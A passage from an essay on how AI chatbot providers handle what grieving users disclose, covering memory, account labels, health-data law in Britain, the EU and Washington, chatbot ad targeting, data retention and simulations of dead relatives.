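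The user in the most danger may still switch off every safeguard she finds. Under soft paternalism, the provider has to accept this if she is lucid. But if she is as sleepless and deluded as Ms. A was, the provider can learn little from her refusal about what she wants, and the chatbot can ask her again when she has slept.

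## Privacy of what a chatbot learns about a loss

To pause promotions after a death, the provider has to keep a record of the death. Most of the privacy risk to a grieving user comes from what the provider does with such information after the conversation ends.

Suppose Martin, who is 61, asks a chatbot to help with an email to his manager and types, "my wife died on Sunday." The provider can do four things with that sentence:

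- **Reply to it.** The chatbot offers sympathy and drafts a short email asking for leave.
- **Remember it.** The chatbot stores the sentence, or a summary, and draws on it next month.
- **Label the account.** Software marks Martin as "recently bereaved" in a field that the company's other systems can search.
- **Pass it on.** The company tells its staff, an advertiser, Martin's daughter or the police.

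A chatbot's memory of a user's loss and a label on that user's record can hold the same words, but the chatbot uses the memory only when it talks to that user, while an employee could use the label to list everyone widowed this month. In 2014 the American retailer OfficeMax sent Mike Seay an envelope with "Daughter Killed in Car Crash" printed under his name. His daughter had died in a crash the year before. OfficeMax blamed an error in a mailing list it had rented from another company, but somebody had first recorded her death as customer data.

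### The norms of the setting

In her 2004 article *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and that a company violates their privacy when it moves the information in a way that breaks those norms. To judge whether a company has done so, one asks who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it was shared.

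This explains why information can be private without being secret. The local paper may have printed a death notice for Martin's wife, but he would still have good reason to be angry if his doctor sold an estate agent a list of newly widowed patients.

The theory is harder to apply to a chatbot because the setting is new. A friend who hears about the death may tell other friends so that they bring food. A therapist may tell almost nobody, and a shop may keep a customer record. Teo and colleagues point out that companion chatbots encourage users to talk about themselves and act caring, so the setting feels like a friendship even though a company runs it. A company that invites confidences this way should at least follow a confidant's norms. A general assistant that drafts emails is more like a secretary, but a good secretary also wouldn't tell an advertiser about the death.

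Replying to Martin raises no difficulty, since he mentioned the death so that the chatbot would take it into account.

A chatbot's use of what it remembers about a death is acceptable in some later conversations but not in others. Martin may be glad if the chatbot remembers his wife's death when he plans a holiday, but not if it mentions her in a letter to his landlord. *PersistBench* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually seem to load a fixed set of memories at the start of every conversation, so the model would have information about the death even when he asked about a spreadsheet. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) tested models on tasks such as applying for a loan, with labels showing which remembered details belonged in each. It found that training a model to be more helpful could make it worse at leaving out details that didn't belong. In one example, a model brought up an inheritance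 dispute in a visa application.

A label takes information that Martin shared with the chatbot, not the marketing department, out of the conversation. He might still accept a label that stopped the company from sending him anniversary offers, if he knew about it and could remove it.

Sharing this information needs a separate justification for each recipient. An employee may have to read a conversation to check a safety alert, and Carter (2026) notes in *Is ChatGPT Safe?* that OpenAI can review flagged chats. That doesn't justify telling Martin's daughter. Sharing with the police is a particular worry because mourners often blame themselves. In August 2025 OpenAI said it might refer imminent threats to other people to the police, but was not referring cases of self-harm. A system that also looked for confessions could mistake "I killed her, I should have called the ambulance" for one.

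### Whether grief is health data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, including data about health, religion and sexual orientation. Britain has kept a very similar law. A company may use such data only if it meets one of a few conditions. For a chatbot, the most suitable condition is usually the user's explicit consent.

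Neither bereavement nor emotion is a special category of data, so information about a user's grief gets this protection only if it reveals something that is, such as the user's health. According to *What is special category data?* (2024), from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, health data includes anything that reveals the state of someone's physical or mental health. A company also handles special category data if it intends to infer something about a person's health, or to treat the person differently because of such an inference, even if the inference is uncertain or wrong.

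The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors, insurers and their contractors but not an ordinary chatbot. Washington State's My Health My Data Act fills part of this gap. Its definitions, in *RCW 19.373.010*, cover information that identifies someone's past, present or future physical or mental health, including conclusions that a company draws from other data, for example by machine learning.

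The table applies both tests to information a provider might hold about Martin. No court has ruled on any of these cases, so the answers are the most likely readings.

| What the provider holds | Health data under British guidance? | Health data in Washington? |
|---|---|---|
| "My wife died on Sunday" | Probably not | Probably not |
| "I've hardly slept since the funeral" | Yes | Yes |
| "I see a grief counsellor on Fridays" | Yes | Yes |
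| A label: "recently bereaved, pause offers" | Probably not, if it responds only to the death | Probably not |
| A score for his risk of prolonged grief disorder | Yes, even if the score is wrong | Yes |

EU courts may be stricter than the ICO. MediaLaws' *Comment on CJEU C-21/23 “Lindenapotheke”* explains that in 2024 the EU's highest court read "health data" broadly enough to cover online orders for non-prescription medicines, even though customers might be buying for someone else. A court that reads the term this broadly could easily apply it to the label "recently bereaved". The European Commission had considered changing the rules on sensitive data but dropped the idea from its proposed GDPR reform, according to Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*.

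If a woman had typed Martin's sentence, "my wife died on Sunday", it would have extra protection because it would reveal her sexual orientation. The ICO says a statement that one man is married to another reveals both men's sexual orientation. A Jewish user who mentions sitting shiva also reveals their religion. A provider that decides bereavement is not a sensitive category could therefore still store sensitive data about many bereaved people.

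In Washington, a company needs consent to collect health data beyond what it needs to provide the service a person asked for. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. The Washington State Attorney General's Office's *My Health My Data FAQ* (2025) says people's right to deletion extends to archives and backups. People can also sue over violations. Nevada has a narrower law that doesn't let individuals sue. General privacy laws in many other states protect some health data, often only a diagnosis or condition, so an American mourner's rights depend heavily on where they live.

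### Noticing grief without collecting more

Data minimisation is the GDPR's rule that a company should use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. It seems to conflict with any duty to look out for vulnerable users, because a provider can't notice grief without analysing what people write.

Most of the safeguards that a grieving user needs don't conflict with privacy. The chatbot has to process Martin's sentence to answer it, and it needs no further data to answer kindly. A conflict arises if the provider searches everyone's past conversations for signs of a death. In the earlier example of a million users, the detector wrongly flagged 29,100 people. The ICO says that a company using inferences to decide how to treat people must still avoid inaccurate or irrelevant data, and 29,100 false records of a death would be hard to defend. None of the main companion-chatbot laws requires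 providers to detect bereavement, so providers can't claim that those laws required the search.

A provider can avoid most of this by asking. The chatbot could write, "Would you like me to remember this, so that you don't have to explain it again?" If it also says what it will use the memory for, a clear yes from Martin could serve as explicit consent. Silence wouldn't count as consent, and he has other things on his mind that week, so the chatbot should ask once and store nothing if he doesn't answer.

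Asking for consent doesn't solve every legal problem. If Martin writes about his insomnia, the model processes health data as soon as it reads the message, before anyone could ask him. Every chatbot that people confide in has this problem, and making the chatbot ignore him would be an absurd solution.

### What advertisers can gain from a loss

Undertakers are not the only businesses that would pay to reach Martin. He may soon need a probate lawyer and perhaps a smaller house.

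OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its Free and Go plans. By August it had launched them in five more countries, including Britain and Japan, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Advertisers receive totals such as views and clicks, not conversations. OpenAI chooses which ad to show by matching it to the topic of the conversation and, if personalisation is on, to the user's past chats.

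OpenAI first promised to keep ads away from sensitive subjects, but it was unclear whether these included grief. Its *Ad policies* (2026), updated on November 20, largely clarifies this by listing grief and loneliness among the vulnerabilities that make a conversation unsuitable for ads. It also excludes conversations that show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. This is an improvement, and it goes further than any law requires for bereaved people.

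However, under the policy, a passing reference alone doesn't necessarily rule out ads. Martin's sentence was a passing reference in a request for help with an email. OpenAI also has to classify a conversation as being about grief before it can keep ads out, so even this protection involves an inference about the user. The company could limit the intrusion by judging each conversation separately and not storing the result.

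A larger gap is that the ban on ads in sensitive conversations controls only where ads appear, so it doesn't stop those conversations from influencing which ads a user sees later. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* lists past chats and memory among the signals that can help select a personalised ad, and it makes no exception for chats about a death. Martin could therefore mention his wife on Tuesday and see no ad, then ask how to get rid of a wardrobe on Thursday and see one for a house-clearance firm. OpenAI may already filter out such signals, but it should promise to do so. Until then, Martin can turn off personalisation or use Temporary Chat, which shows no ads and doesn't use memory.

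A company can also change its policy. Search Engine Journal reports that in April OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. The marketing firm SE Ranking later found ads on 28.69% of the commercial healthcare prompts it tried. OpenAI could narrow the exclusion for grief in the same way.

Since December 16, 2025, Meta has used what people type or say to its chatbot, Meta AI, to select ads on Facebook and Instagram. Tech.co's *Meta Will Start Using Your AI Chats to Target Ads at You* says that users can't opt out, and lists religion, politics, health, race and sexual orientation as excluded topics. Grief is not on the list, so Martin would be protected only if Meta counted a death in the family as a health topic. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) notes that the policy does not apply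 in the EU, Britain or South Korea.

The privacy group EPIC has asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to act against Meta's practice, arguing that conversations reveal far more than ordinary browsing data. Senator Edward Markey warned in a letter to OpenAI that advertising could exploit a user's emotional connection with a chatbot. This concern applies especially to mourners. A widow who thinks of her chatbot as a confidant may trust an ad beneath its reply, even a clearly labelled one, more than the same ad in a newspaper.

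European law offers some protection. OpenAI's EU privacy policy requires consent for personalised ads, but not for generic ads based on the current chat, according to Cornelißen's *ChatGPT-Werbung* (2026). The EU's Digital Services Act also bans ads that target people by profiling them with special category data, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026). But that ban covers online platforms, which the Act defines as services that spread users' content to the public, so a private chat may not qualify. Bereavement alone also may not be special category data.

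Earlier cases suggest that these worries are reasonable. The Washington Attorney General's FAQ cites 2012 media reports about a retailer that gave shoppers a "pregnancy prediction score" based on what they bought. In 2017 *The Australian* reported on a leaked Facebook document describing how the company could tell when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook replied that it did not offer tools to target people by their emotional state. In 2023 the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC accused it of sharing customers' health information with Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising, despite promising to keep it private. Many customers had given that information while looking for a therapist.

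### Remembering less, and its limits

The safest technical choice is for the chatbot to use what it learns about a loss only within that conversation. The company then has no separate note to leak, sell or hand over, although the conversation itself may remain in Martin's history. But when Martin starts a new conversation next week, he would have to explain again that his wife had died.

Remembering a person but not their death can be worse than remembering neither. In 2018 the American journalist Gillian Brockell described how technology companies that had detected her pregnancy, but not her son's stillbirth, kept showing her ads for baby products. If a chatbot had stored "married to Anne" a year earlier and then discarded Martin's sentence, it might suggest a restaurant for their anniversary. When a user mentions a death, the chatbot should at least offer to correct or remove old memories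 that assume the person is alive.

Deleting chats quickly limits the damage from a leak, but a provider can't always delete them on schedule. According to Carter, OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days unless it has legal or safety reasons to keep them. In May 2025 a court hearing a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, and the order stayed in force until September. During those months, a grieving user who deleted a chat could not have it removed from OpenAI's servers.

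A standard expiry date for the chatbot's notes also doesn't suit grief. The widowed men in the Australian study were loneliest in the second year, long after a 30-day note would have expired. Martin could choose how long the chatbot keeps a note, and the chatbot could ask him before renewing it.

Letting users see and delete memories is a good safeguard for people who look at their settings. Many won't, and deleting a memory may not be enough if the chatbot can also search old conversations. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) describes another approach, which groups memories by area of life so that details from one area don't appear in another. But a death is hard to confine to one group, as with Martin's email to his manager, which concerned both his job and his wife.

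Aggregate analysis counts patterns across many conversations without anyone reading them. Anthropic used it to study 1.5 million Claude conversations. A provider could use it to learn how often mourners say they feel worse after talking to its chatbot. It can't help a particular user, and counts for small groups can still identify people. If a company reported bereaved users by town and language, a count of one Welsh speaker in a village might let neighbours identify that person. Reporting only groups above a minimum size reduces this risk.

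### Whether monitoring makes mourners say less

Nobody appears to have tested whether mourners tell a chatbot less when they know it looks for signs of grief. The closest experiments involve people who are not mourners and other kinds of monitoring.

In 2014 Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues had 239 people answer personal questions from an on-screen interviewer. They told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer and others that a person did. Those who believed a computer was in control were less afraid to disclose personal information and showed sadness more intensely. This suggests that human review of conversations could discourage mourners from confiding in a chatbot, while automated review might discourage them less.

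Exceptions to confidentiality also seem to matter. In a 1997 trial, Carol Ford and colleagues played 562 American teenagers recordings of a doctor's appointment that differed in what the doctor promised about confidentiality. Of those who heard some promise of confidentiality, 46.5% said they would disclose sensitive information, compared with 39% of those who heard none. Of those who heard a promise without exceptions, 72% said they would return, compared with 62% of those who were told when confidentiality might be broken. The teenagers were predicting their behavior in an imagined appointment, and bereaved adults may react differently.

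People seem less cautious when they use real chatbots. The American women in the study of sexual and reproductive health feared that companies would use their questions for advertising, but the researchers still found many sensitive disclosures. The women may have accepted the risk because they needed an answer, or may not have known how much the company kept. Grieving users may have similar reasons to keep using a chatbot, so their continued use doesn't prove that they agree to what the company does with their words.

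A company would do better to explain its monitoring in a sentence when it first affects the user, and to monitor little enough that the explanation doesn't put people off. For example, "I won't show you offers for a while" is much easier to accept than "We have detected that you are bereaved." Monitoring users secretly so that they don't hold back would keep mourners talking only by hiding a fact that might change what they say. Once they found out, some would stop confiding in any chatbot.

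### The wife's messages and the living relatives

A widower who wants a simulation of his wife may upload ten years of her messages. The GDPR does not protect dead people's data, though EU countries can make their own rules, and France lets people leave instructions for their data. Manevich and Haber (2026), in *Non-death loss and GenAI*, note that any consent to such a simulation usually comes after the death, from the estate or the family. Relatives may then disagree, for example if the widower wants to talk to the simulation and his wife's sister wants her left in peace.

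The messages also contain other people's secrets. The sister may have written to Martin's wife in confidence about her own divorce, without agreeing to share it with a chatbot company. That confidence deserves respect even though Martin's wife has died. The sister is alive, so the GDPR still protects data about her.

The cause of death can also reveal information about living relatives. If Martin's wife died of Huntington's disease, each of their children had a one in two chance of inheriting it, and some people at risk choose not to be tested. A provider that stores the diagnosis in Martin's account also holds information about his children's health. The provider should let Martin choose which messages to include in the simulation, use them only for that purpose, and delete its copies when he closes the simulation.
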